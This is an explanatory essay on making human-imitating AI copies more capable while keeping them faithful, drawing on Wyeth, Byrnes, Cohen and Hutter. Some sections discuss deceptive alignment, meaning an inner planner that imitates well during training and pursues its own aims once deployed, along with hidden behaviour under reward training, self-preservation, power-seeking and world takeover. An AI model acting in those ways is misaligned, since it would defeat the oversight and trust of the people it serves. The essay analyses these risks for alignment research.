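# Making a human-imitating AI more capable while keeping it like the person it imitates

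## Imitating a person, and what speed alone can add

Imitation learning means training an AI system by example. A designer records what a demonstrator does in many situations, then trains a model to do the same in similar situations. The first stage of training a large language model, where the model learns to continue text that people have written, is imitation learning on a very large scale.

Some researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them) see a further use for imitation. If a system acts as one particular person would, and others have good reason to trust that person, the system should be about as trustworthy. Because it is software, its owners can also run it fast and in many copies. Cole Wyeth and Steven Byrnes, two alignment researchers, argued in 2025 and 2026 about what else the owners could add to make it more capable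 before it stopped acting like the person at all. They drew on older disputes among Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter.

The *original* is the person being imitated, and the *copy* is the system trained to act as the original would. A copy is *faithful* to the extent that it acts that way. *Speedup* means running the copy faster than a human thinks, or running many copies at once, with nothing else changed. *Augmentation* means any addition that lets the copy do what the original could not do even with more time.

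### From a record to a model

The raw material is a long record of one person's working life. At each moment $t$ it holds a history $h_t$, which is everything the original has seen and done so far, and an action $a_t$, which is what the original did next: the next word typed, say, or the next file opened. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat both the demonstrator and the imitator as *policies*, rules for picking an action given past interactions. Nobody can write down the original's policy. The copy's policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h)$ is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, and training looks for parameters that make the following loss small:

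$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The network takes in a history and outputs a probability for each possible next action. The training program looks up what the person did next and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that action more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times, moving to another moment in the record each time.

Suppose the person being imitated handles refund requests and approves nine in ten of those that come with a certain kind of letter. A model that gives approval a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.33 on such letters. A model that gives it 0.999 has an average loss of about 0.69, hardly better than guessing by coin toss, because it assigns a probability of only 0.001 to the refusals that make up a tenth of the cases. Imitation training therefore moves the model toward the person's actual habits,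 including their inconsistency, whether or not a different refund policy would work better. Reinforcement learning (RL), the main alternative, trains a system to choose actions that earn a higher numerical reward, but by itself it doesn't keep the system to the way a person would earn that reward.

The copy learns from histories produced by the original's choices, but once it starts to act, its own choices produce the histories, and one slip can lead to situations the original would never have been in. This kind of difference between training and use is called a *distribution shift*. Cohen and colleagues have a remedy for a very general setting, in which the world never resets. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and, with the probability left over, asks the demonstrator what to do. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator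 acting throughout, its probability under the imitator has an upper bound too, and that the questions rapidly become rarer. However, the original has to be available to answer them, and for a copy running a hundred times faster than its original, an hour's wait for an answer lasts about four days.

### Why a faithful copy would share the person's values

In a critique of Christiano's plan for building strong AI out of imitated humans, Yudkowsky granted that an exact imitation of a human would have exactly that human's alignment. This carries some weight because he has spent years arguing that most plans for safe AI fail. He would more or less trust some people, including Christiano, with control of the whole future, expecting them to hand it back later. He did not extend this concession to a system trained by RL to win a person's approval.

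Yudkowsky thinks the difference is in what a trainer can check. Suppose the trainer rewards programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. Running a program shows whether it solves the cube, but not whether it also does something else. Yudkowsky imagines one that also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile-phone signals. Rewarding the visible result doesn't rule out hidden behavior like this. An exact imitation of an honest programmer does, because its programs have the same properties as the ones the programmer would write.

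The concession covers only exact imitation, which Yudkowsky thinks would be very hard to achieve. He points out that building a Go program that a scholar could not distinguish from the old master Shusaku is harder than building one that beats Shusaku. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible and planned to rely on other safeguards as well.

Wyeth argues that an AI aligned with someone needs a model of that person detailed enough to contain their preferences, and must also care about those preferences. Theע second requirement is surprisingly hard to get exactly right. An imitator can skip it, because running a good model of a person already pursues that person's ends as the person would. Wyeth adds that the model must keep acting like the person in new circumstances and over long runs, which he acknowledges is not easy.

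In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* he starts by imagining a limiting case, in which a scan of someone's brain runs as software at higher speed. He is confident that such an emulation would typically care at least a little about its original, and that if it ever held all the power, it would guard the original carefully. He allows for exceptions, such as an emulation under torture or one run 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it goes insane. He also expects a one-off emulation to drift away from its original over time unless someone takes countermeasures. This argument is about brain scans, and it applies to a network that has learned from a record of someone's behaviour only if the network has come to work like that person internally.

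Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, do not need this assumption because they argue from outward behaviour. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human in both respects, and anyone could tell the difference. An advanced imitation learner imitates well because its training optimises for that, so it very probably would not take control or let everyone die. Anyone who claims otherwise needs to explain carefully how the training went wrong.

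The argument is good, but its conclusion is narrow, because a copy can fall far short of ending the world and still lie, steal or grab for power, as people do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a system trained on human behaviour should be expected to absorb malicious conduct and drives such as self-preservation and power-seeking along with the skills. It adds that the danger grows when the system is more capable than the people it imitates or can act at greater speed and scale. In *A world of competing human emulations*, a discussion of Wyeth's proposal, one participant worries that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and that uploading would allow larger ones than have ever existed. Choosing one trustworthy person to copy addresses only part of this worry, because the historical record that Cohen and Hutter rely on covers only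 people with ordinary human powers, and nobody has ever existed as a million copies thinking a hundred times faster than everyone else. A perfectly faithful copy in that position would do whatever the original would do there, but no one, including the original, has been able to find out what that is.

### A planner behind the imitation

A faithful copy of a person makes plans because people do, and its plans serve the person's ends. Critics of imitation learning worry about a different planner, one that produces the imitation as a means to some end of its own. Both planners get the same training loss as long as their predictions are correct.

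Yudkowsky illustrates this with an alien actress who plays a human so well that she must be cleverer than that human. Wyeth explains that a program can simulate a person by producing one plausible next action, which takes about as much computation as running the simulation once. To do well on the loss, it must assign a probability to each action, which may mean running the simulation many times and gathering statistics. This takes even more computation when the probabilities depend on what came before. The imitator's task is therefore harder than being the person, and training might solve it by building a powerful problem-solver inside the network. Wyeth thinks the argument is sound but finds it unclear whether such a problem-solver would have any goal beyond predicting well.

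Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments that a human-imitating AI, or something like it, would want more and act on that desire. Two of these arguments show what the disagreement depends on.

One argument, which goes back to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, is that the part of the network that directs attention will try to take control of the world. Good prediction requires decisions about what to think about next, those decisions serve the goal of predicting accurately, and nearly any goal is easier to reach for someone who controls the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that to plan a takeover, that part needs a model in which its choices affect the world outside the computer. A much simpler model, in which its choices affect only the calculation now running, explains all its past experience equally well, because engineers build computers so that an unfinished calculation does not affect its surroundings.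 Occam's razor therefore favors the simpler model, which gives that part no reason to consider the outside world.

Cohen and Hutter deny that an imitator gets the larger model automatically by learning to predict people. A critic can argue that it does, because predicting people requires understanding the Earth, and the Earth includes this computer. But choosing between actions requires knowing what would happen under actions one does not take, and an accurate model of the world as it is contains only the action that was taken. Linking possible choices to their outside effects requires an additional component, which more knowledge of physics would not supply.

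The other argument, known as deceptive alignment, comes from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2019. In this argument, the hidden planner understands that it is in training. It imitates well so that the updates leave its parameters alone, and it waits until deployment to pursue its own aims. Cohen and Hutter make two objections. First, the planner would have to believe that it lives in a world that continues after the next update, and nothing in the task of prediction favours that belief over a simpler one. Second, for such a network to score well, some part of it must work out what the human would do, and the planner's only useful job during training is to let that answer through unchanged. A constant could do the same job, so training will tend to replace the planner with one or put its parameters to better use. They expect this to happen even where planner and imitator share parameters,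 much as a network that once learned to name artists from recordings would lose that ability if its later training used only pictures. They do not call this argument conclusive, since it depends on how the network is built and nobody knows how future networks will be built.

The reply is weakest on what happens partway through training. David Krueger, whose 2019 post is the source of another of the six arguments, suggested that a neural network might learn in jumps. It might first learn that the person plans, and only later that the person plans lazily, by rules of thumb and within limits. In between, the network could plan without any human restraint. Cohen answered that a predictor that weighs hypotheses properly would immediately discard the hypothesis of unlimited planning, because the record contains no takeovers. Krueger thought this was a very good argument but was unsure how decisive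 it was, because he had in mind real networks rather than ideal predictors.

Wyeth, who needs imitation to be safe, is less sure than Cohen and Hutter that it is. He suspects that imitation learning with very large networks is unsafe by default, but claims that some safe method should exist, and he sketches one. If what the model can see fully determined a person's next action, predicting the action would take no more computation than simulating it, and the alien actress would lose her advantage. So he would give the model recordings of the original's brain activity, which make the next action far easier to predict. The recordings alone would teach the model to read off decisions already made, so he would supply older and older ones as training went on. He would also start from an untrained network instead of a large existing model, so that if the precautions failed, the result would at least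 not begin much smarter than the original.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) focuses on deployment. Its design forbids any training signal that depends on how the predictor's outputs affect the world. This rules out even keeping whichever saved version of the model made fewer errors after release, because that would favour versions that steer events toward their predictions. The paper accepts that an inner planner might still arise by accident, but concludes that deployment behind a guardrail is safe if the predictor meets a stated bound, whether its errors come from a hidden planner or from ordinary inaccuracy. A developer would then have to establish that the bound holds, though this is a more definite task than proving that no planner exists.

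So far this dispute rests on arguments alone, since no one has run an experiment on a faithful copy of a person. Cohen and Hutter show that the published disaster stories have gaps, but they don't show that training will produce a faithful copy. Everything that follows about speed assumes that it has.

### What speed buys

Suppose someone runs a faithful copy of a person at 100 times human speed. In one calendar week, the copy does 100 weeks of thinking, or about 1.9 subjective years. A thousand subjective years take ten calendar years. A million such copies do about 1.9 million person-years of thinking in a week, but each copy has only had about 1.9 years to learn a subject or pursue a line of thought.

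| Calendar time at 100× | One copy | A million copies |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.9 years | 1.9 million person-years, in pieces of 1.9 years |
| Ten weeks | 19 years | 19 million person-years, in pieces of 19 years |
| Ten years | 1,000 years | One billion person-years, in pieces of 1,000 years |

These figures apply only to thinking. Events in the outside world don't speed up, so the copy waits 1.9 subjective years for a laboratory test that takes a week. A project that needs ten years of thought and one year of waiting for results would take the original eleven years. The copy finishes it in 1.1 years, ten times faster than the original, although it thinks a hundred times faster.

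Even so, it is a great deal of work, and Byrnes asked Wyeth why that wouldn't be enough. Byrnes doubts that imitation could produce a faithful copy of an adult, including the way that adult goes on learning. But if it could, he asked, why not just make a million copies, run them at 100 times speed and set them to work on the risks from AI? Wyeth gave three reasons for wanting more.

No human has lived for 1,000 years, so it is hard to say what a faithful copy of a person would do in year 900, let alone test for it. A run that long is a distribution shift with no right answer to compare the copy against. This is less of a problem for shorter runs. At 100 times human speed, a forty-year career takes about five months. An operator could stop each copy at that point and restart from the original snapshot, though this would lose whatever the copy had learned and not written down. Those forty years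 would still be odd, because the outside world would barely change during them.

Short runs on many problems in parallel avoid the thousand-year question, and Wyeth agrees that they are powerful. His second reason is that they probably give much less capability than easier ways of using the same computers. Such a loss is called an *alignment tax*, which is the capability, money or time that someone gives up by choosing a safer design over the most capable one. He writes in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* that pure imitation almost certainly makes worse use of extra computing power than the usual recipe of training a huge general model and then applying RL. This may be partly because an imitator has to reproduce the person's slips and stray associations even when the task doesn't need them, while an RL system can model people as coarsely as its goal allows.

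How much this matters depends on the form of the tax. If the copy always needed ten times the computing power of its rival, ten times the budget would make up for it, and Wyeth thinks people might well pay, since they would trust a copy of themselves more than a chatbot. But he guesses, without offering any measurement, that the gap is worse than any constant factor, because human brains are inefficient and have no native way of rapidly improving themselves. In that case, no fixed multiple of the budget would close it.

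Wyeth's last reason is that at some point a plan has to go qualitatively past human level, and speed does not do that. *MONA* (2025), a paper on a cautious form of RL, makes the same point in technical terms. It classes imitation as a "0-step" improvement over the expert, because a perfect imitator does only as well as the expert in each situation. Running it faster produces decisions of the same quality sooner. Christiano is more hopeful about what ordinary thinking can reach. He expects that people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person had only a short time. If he is right, extra time helps more than Wyeth allows, and augmentation is mainly a way of reaching those answers sooner.

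Byrnes's question is still a reasonable one despite all this, because a million capable and trustworthy researchers, each doing nineteen years of work in ten weeks, might be enough for a bounded job such as working out how to build the next system safely. Wyeth comes close to agreeing. He thinks that running copies of ourselves at high speed is a way forward if people can pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research. If they cannot, the copies will need to improve to keep up with rivals that aren't held back by efforts to keep them aligned. How much augmentation is worth its risks therefore depends partly on how much time there is before others build more dangerous AI. The possible augmentations are memory and tools, learning that lasts, structured deliberation by one copy or many, advice from a more capable system, and training for better results. The improved system could also be copied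 and the process repeated.

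## What it means for an augmented copy to stay like the original

A successful augmentation makes the copy do things the original would not have done. If faithfulness only meant doing what the original would do, every useful addition would count as a failure. Anyone who wants to improve a copy and still trust it therefore has to decide how it should still resemble the original. At least four kinds of resemblance are possible, and the same behaviour can count as faithful under one but not another.

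### Four kinds of resemblance

The person who handles refund requests in the earlier example remembers the last few weeks well but hardly anything older. Her employer has a faithful copy of her and gives it perfect recall, so it remembers every letter each customer has sent. One customer now writes that his washing machine broke in the same week that he lost his job. He sent nearly the same letter two years ago and again last spring. She would have forgotten both letters and approved the refund, but the copy remembers them and refuses.

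*Same-situation resemblance* means that the copy responds to the same letter as the original would. Imitation training is meant to produce this resemblance, but the copy has just failed to show it, and will fail again whenever its extra memory changes how it responds.

*Bounded harm* is the weaker requirement that harmful events be no more likely than if the original had done the job herself. Refusing one refund is a small harm at most, so the copy may still meet this requirement. But the copy also remembers what customers wrote about their illnesses and divorces over ten years, including details the original had forgotten and so could not have leaked. A cleverly worded letter might get the copy to repeat some of this to a stranger.

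The copy has *same-aid resemblance* if it does what she would have done with the old letters on her desk too. She might also have refused. Or she might have noticed the dates, phoned the customer and learned that he does seasonal work and loses his job every year. In that case the copy's refusal is a mistake, even though it looked like a natural result of remembering more.

*Endorsement* means that the original, knowing the facts and having thought it over, approves of what the copy does. A copy can have either endorsement or same-aid resemblance without the other. If the original had ten years of letters before her every day, she might grow suspicious and judge each customer by the worst thing he ever wrote. A copy that did the same would match her exactly, but she might be ashamed of how they both behaved. She might be glad if the copy had all the letters and stayed as generous as she used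 to be, even though she could not have done so herself.

Bounded harm is the easiest of the four to state mathematically, and Cohen and colleagues proved roughly this kind of guarantee for their question-asking imitator. They illustrate it with a woman who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. She picks partly at random, because the clients like variety, and a client quits once the choices no longer look like a sample from the mixture he wants. The restaurants differ from run to run, but the clients should hardly ever quit. Over 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator handed the choice back to her an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit. However, a copy that ignored its letters and did nothing all day might also satisfy bounded harm.

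Same-aid resemblance is the more natural target for most augmentations, because people trust the original for the way she uses whatever she has. But it compares the copy to the original as she would be after having the aid for a while. Nobody has met that version of her, and the aid may have changed her.

### Whether people keep their values as they become more capable

Wyeth bases the case for augmentation on how people ordinarily improve. A person can study decision theory and make better decisions without turning against her earlier aims, and most people expect to do better by their own standards if they have more time to think. If people can become more capable in this way while keeping their values, a copy could in principle do the same.

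One reader of his proposal objected that this contradicts common experience. The reader had overcome a good deal of conditioning and state propaganda, and was now quite unaligned with their past self. Education regularly changes people in this way, even in less dramatic circumstances.

Some of these changes are smaller than they look. If a student who has always cared about animals stops eating pork after learning how pig farms work, she has changed her behaviour but not her aims. But when an economics student comes to care less about fairness, the student's aims have changed. These two kinds of change are often hard to tell apart, even for the person concerned.

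The reader's case is harder because the earlier self, who still believed the propaganda, would probably have rejected the later one. If the earlier self has the final say, nobody can escape a false belief they are attached to. But letting the later self decide would allow almost any change, since someone recruited by a cult is also glad to have joined. A compromise is to ask the earlier self about the process instead of the result. Many people would agree in advance to read widely, hear the other side and be free to stop, without knowing where it would lead them. This is probably the most useful form of endorsement for a copy, though it depends on whether the original can recognise a process that would corrupt her.

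So the objection is correct about people, but it doesn't rule out a faithful augmented copy, because the copy should change too. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) suggests that the best possible clone diverges from the original as she would have diverged from herself. A person's life could go many ways from any given day, so Brunet asks the clone to match the range of responses she might come to have and how likely each is. He calls this climate fidelity, in contrast to matching the single path her life happens to take.

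If the original would have become worse with the aid, a copy that behaves exactly as she would with the same aid will become worse too. Whoever chooses the original therefore has to judge how she would handle being far more capable. The closest evidence is how she behaved after much smaller gains in skill, money or authority.

### Measuring closeness in two directions

Researchers often measure how close a copy is to a person with the KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same actions, it is

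$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

Suppose the actions come from $P$, and an observer who doesn't know this is trying to decide whether they come from $P$ or $Q$. The KL divergence is the average evidence each action gives in favour of $P$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The order of $P$ and $Q$ matters because the average is taken over actions drawn from whichever distribution comes first.

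$\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{copy})$ is large when the copy gives very little probability to something the person regularly does, while $\mathrm{KL}(\text{copy}\,\|\,\text{person})$ is large when the copy does things she hardly ever does. If she approves nine in ten refund requests of a certain kind and an overconfident copy approves 999 in 1,000, the first divergence is about 0.37 and the second is about 0.10.

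Imitation training reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{copy})$, because its average loss equals that divergence plus a constant that reflects the person's own inconsistency. For safety, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{copy}\,\|\,\text{person})$ is usually more relevant, since it is large when the copy does things the person wouldn't.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show how far the two can come apart, using an example with a single yes-or-no action. To make it concrete, let the action be sending a customer's file to a stranger, which the trusted person never does. A model that has learned from her record gives this action a probability of 0.0001, because a finite record cannot completely rule it out. Then

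$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model}) = 1 \cdot \log\frac{1}{0.9999} \approx 0.0001,$$

which is excellent imitation. Now someone puts into use a policy identical to the model. Its divergence from the model is exactly zero. But its divergence from the person contains the term $0.0001 \cdot \log(0.0001/0)$, which is infinite. The policy is at no distance from a model that is within 0.0001 of the person, and it is infinitely far from the person. Ordinary distances can't behave like this. If a shop is next door to a house and the house is close to a station, the shop has to be close to the station too.

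An infinite divergence means only that a single such action would prove that the actor was not her. The divergence would also be infinite if the action were harmless, such as using a semicolon when she never does. The practical problem is that over 10,000 decisions, the policy will send out about one file, whereas she would have sent none. Developers who then train a copy for reward often use a KL limit to keep it close to its imitative model, but this limit doesn't remove mistakes already in that model.

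### Augmenting the person or augmenting the copy

The refund clerk's employer could make a copy of her with perfect recall in two ways. It could give her software that brings up a customer's old letters, record her working with it for a year, and train a copy on the record. Or it could train a copy on her ordinary work and give the copy the old letters afterwards.

If the person gets the aid first, the record includes her use of it, so making the aided copy resemble the aided person requires only ordinary imitation. Wyeth favours this order in his own scheme, in which a person works with an advisor and the copy learns from what they do together. The distribution shift then falls mainly on the person, because her reputation rests on years of work without the aid, while the record covers her first year with it, when she is still finding out how it affects her judgement. The copy also undergoes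 a shift if its owners run it for longer than she has had the aid.

This order is also slow, because every new aid needs a new record and she can only produce one at human speed. She can also only show how to use aids that a human can use. A reader asked Wyeth how a person would produce enough data for even the first copy, and whether the data would cover enough of the situations the copy might meet. Wyeth expects future methods to solve this by generalising better, before any system becomes dangerous.

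Augmenting the copy is easier, because the employer can use her whole ordinary record and try a dozen aids in an afternoon. But she never had a two-year-old letter in front of her in that record, so the copy faces unfamiliar inputs as soon as the recall is switched on. It might treat the old letters as new and answer all three. It might react as people generally do to someone who keeps asking for money, which it could have learned from other text. Or it might do what she would do. These possibilities fit the record equally well, so a low training loss gives no reason to expect the copy to act as she would.

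The direct test is to give the original the same aid, give her and the copy the same new cases, and compare their decisions. The clerk and the copy could each decide a few hundred requests with the old letters and a few hundred similar ones without them. The four sets of decisions would show whether the aid changes the copy's decisions in the same direction as hers, and by as much. The clerk should also decide some of the cases again a few weeks later, because she won't fully agree with her earlier decisions, and the copy shouldn't be expected to agree with her more than she agrees with herself.

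For open-ended work, where there is no list of answers to compare, Brunet proposes a judge who tries to tell the augmented copy from the original. The judge's *distinguishing advantage* is $|2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1|$. A judge who is right half the time is guessing and has an advantage of 0, and one who is right three times in four has an advantage of 0.5. A judge who is always wrong has an advantage of 1, because picking the wrong one every time requires noticing a difference. The result depends heavily on the conditions. Ten exchanges spread over six months will probably expose different faults than ten thousand exchanges in one week, and a spouse will notice things that a stranger can't.

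In *Individual Turing Test* (2026), five strangers and seven acquaintances of a person chose between the person's real replies and several simulated versions. The strangers picked some simulations at least as often as the real replies, but the acquaintances picked the real replies most often. Twelve judges are very few, but the result fits Brunet's distinction between seeming human and seeming to be one particular human. Only the second matters for a copy that people are supposed to trust as they trust the original.

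Comparisons like these can't settle everything. To be 95% confident that a copy leaks fewer than one file per 10,000 decisions, a tester needs about 30,000 decisions without a leak. The tester can run the copy that many times but won't ask the clerk to make that many decisions. For rare and serious acts, the tester has to assume that the clerk would never do them, and check the copy against that assumption. When no human could use the aid, there is no aided original to compare the copy with.

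### How small errors add up

Testing a copy case by case measures its error rate in situations like those the original gets into. But over a long run, the copy's own mistakes can lead it into different situations. Ross and Bagnell analysed this problem in an influential 2010 paper.

Suppose the copy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in situations the original would have been in, and a run lasts $T$ steps. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong, so a first mistake at step $t$ leads to about $T - t$ more. Summing over all possible $t$ gives an expected total of roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ wrong steps, and Ross and Bagnell's bound on the total is $T^2\varepsilon$. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the total would be only $T\varepsilon$.

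With an error rate of 0.0001 and a run of 10,000 steps, the quadratic bound allows 10,000 errors, which is vacuous because the run has only 10,000 steps. The linear bound allows about one. The actual worst case is somewhat better than the quadratic bound. The copy has about a 37% chance of finishing without a slip, but on average it spends about 3,700 steps off course, which would still make it useless for most purposes.

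Which figure is more accurate depends largely on whether the copy's mistakes can be undone. If the copy wrongly refuses a refund, it can apologise and correct the mistake when the customer complains, but if it sends a file to a stranger, it can't get the file back. Ross and Bagnell derived the linear bound for environments where the expert could recover from a wrong action. Their method also needs the expert during training, to show what she would do in situations the learner reached through its own choices.

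Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that imitation from recordings alone can often do as well. The older analysis first bounds the error at a typical step and then multiplies it to allow for the damage that spreads. Theirs looks at whole runs instead. When training uses the logarithmic loss, as language models do, the losses from every step of a run add together, so a longer run gives a wrong candidate more chances to show itself. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the total loss is at most of the order of

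$$\frac{H \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $H$ is the length of a run, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of recorded runs. This is linear in the length. If what is at stake over a whole run stays fixed however long the run is, the length disappears from the bound altogether. They checked this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. In simplified experiments with language generation it was largely independent of length too, though the results were less clean.

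This removes a general reason to think that long runs are hopeless, but several of its conditions are hard to meet for a copy of a person. The candidate policies have to include the expert's actual policy, and the same policy has to serve at every step, because the quadratic growth returns if each step can have its own. Quadratic growth can also be unavoidable when the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, as people do, unless a further condition similar to recoverability holds. Also, $n$ counts whole runs. A clerk's working days might count as separate runs, but a research project that takes up half a career provides only one.

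The bounds also assume that the copy works in the same environment as the expert did. Adding an aid afterwards changes that environment, so an error rate measured without the aid doesn't carry over, even if long contexts cause no drift in the model itself.

### How closely today's models reproduce particular people

Several research groups have measured how well language models imitate named individuals. Most of them give a general model information about a person and ask it to answer as that person would, rather than training a new network on the person's record.

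*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early attempt to measure how closely a model matches the person it imitates. The researchers recruited 1,052 Americans, had an AI interviewer talk to each of them for two hours about their life and opinions, and put the transcript into a model's prompt. The model and the person then answered the same questions, including 177 from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. The model chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, compared with 27% for random choice. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. The widely quoted result is the ratio of the model's accuracy to the person's own consistency, which averaged 0.85 across participants. A model given only age, gender, race and political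 ideology reached 0.71. In games played for real money, the interviews did not significantly reduce error. A later version of the work, *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (2026), reports an interview-based ratio of 0.83 for the survey.

Researchers now often call such a model a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset for building these twins, collected from 2,058 people who each answered 500 questions on topics including personality, abilities and economic preferences. When participants later answered some of the questions again, they scored 81.7% for agreement with their earlier answers, with partial credit for near misses. The twins scored about 72%, which is 88% of the participants' own score.

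These ratios sound high, but judging them requires knowing how well a model would score without any information about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. They compared full twins with models that had less information. Accuracy again gives credit for near misses, and the correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did the same.

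| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing; the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all of the twins' accuracy comes from general patterns in how people answer. Adding each person's 500 answers raises the correlation somewhat, but it stays low. Peng and colleagues also found that the twins relied on stereotypes and were more rational than the people they imitated.

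Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, went further by separating each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Simply predicting the average answer for everybody beat the language models in all four datasets. In the Twin-2K-500 data, the twins explained only 5.28% of the variation in people's deviations. Because participants had answered twice, Ahn and colleagues could estimate that 61.2% of this variation was stable and the rest was noise that no model could predict. The twins therefore captured about 9% of the stable variation. Most of the stable variation was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. General facts about a person predict these deviations poorly.

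In the data from Peng and colleagues, newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. An ordinary statistical regression on the same personal records explained two to three times as much as the language models did. The regression had an unfair advantage because it could learn from other participants' answers to the same questions, but its result shows that the records contained more about each person than the models used.

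The most important result for imitation learning concerns *fine-tuning*, further training that adjusts a model's parameters. Two of the models had been fine-tuned on human answers, which is closer to making a copy than prompting is. In one of them, the spread of answers rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the twins as a group looked much more like people. Yet both models captured less of what was particular to each individual than they had before fine-tuning. In the worse case, the share of variation explained in this way fell from 5.67% to 0.52%. A tester who checked only whether the outputs seemed human would have counted the change as progress. This doesn't show that imitation of one person must fail, because both models learned from the answers of many people rather than a long record of one.

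Models may also imitate unusual people less accurately than average ones, which matters when choosing whom to copy. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 and three open models people's Facebook posts and had each model fill in a personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. Neither adding the posts nor using longer extracts consistently made the answers more accurate. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait. For people at either end, they often gave middling answers, or did well at one end and badly at the other. These are old models, and filling in a questionnaire is very different from doing someone's job. But a person chosen as the original because she is unusually honest or careful is at one end of a trait. A copy that slides toward the average might still satisfy Cohen and Hutter's argument, which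 requires only that it act like a human and not wipe out humanity, but it would lose the qualities she was chosen for.

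## Adding memory and tools

The simplest augmentations leave the copy's parameters as imitation training set them. The owner can give the copy notes about the past to read before it acts, or connect it to other software so that its actions can do more. Both changes cost the owner little, work immediately, and can be switched off. Leaving the parameters alone can make these changes look safer than they are, because the copy's behavior also depends on its input.

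### A notebook outside the network

A language model keeps nothing from one run to the next unless some other program saves it and feeds it back in. Suppose the refund clerk's copy has just answered a letter. It writes a short note with the customer's name, the complaint and the decision. A storage program files the note together with an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the next letter arrives, the program computes an embedding $u$ for it and compares this with the embedding $v$ of every stored note, usually by their cosine similarity:

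$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two lists point the same way, and close to 0 if the texts are largely unrelated. The program pastes the few highest-scoring notes into the copy's input, above the new letter. The copy reads the notes and the letter, decides, and writes another note.

If $M$ is the notebook and $r$ is the rule for retrieving notes from it, the copy now chooses its response $a$ to a letter $x$ from

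$$\pi_\theta\big(a \mid x,\; r(x, M)\big)$$

The parameters $\theta$ are still the ones that imitation training found, but a copy's behavior also depends on its notebook. Two copies with the same $\theta$ and different notebooks can treat the same customer differently, and one copy can treat a customer differently in June than it did in March because its notebook has changed.

In return, the copy can find a letter from nine years ago and read it word for word, and its owner can give the same notebook to a million other copies in an afternoon. (Whether notes could ever replace learning a new subject is a separate question.)

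The clerk might remember an old case because the customer has her sister's name, or she might not remember it at all. The program retrieves whatever is worded most like the new letter, which may concern a different customer, along with the copy's earlier decision. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three *agents*, which are language models connected to software that lets them act. One queried hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. They found that the models relied heavily on such precedents. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled its old output.

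This helps a copy stay in character as long as the clerk made the old decisions. After a year at work, though, nearly all the notes will be about decisions the copy made.

### Longer inputs instead of notes

An owner who distrusts the retrieval program could instead give the copy the whole past every time, but there is usually too much of it to fit. At 50 letters a working day and 300 words a letter, ten years of correspondence comes to about 35 million words. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models. The one with the most room accepted a million *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the others accepted between 131,000 and 262,000.

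They also found that problems start well before the space runs out. They instructed each model to play one of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the office manager Michael Scott, and continued the dialogue for more than 100 rounds, which was well within the length that the models could accept. At ten points in the dialogue, they tested how well the model still fitted the character. The models gradually lost their characters, and lost them faster when users gave them practical tasks than when users interviewed them about themselves. Their personality traits moved from the character's towards those of the same model with no character assigned.

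This result suggests that a general model instructed to act like the clerk would gradually become less like her and more like a generic assistant. A copy trained on her own record has no instruction to lose track of, so it might stay more like her, but none of the seven models was made that way.

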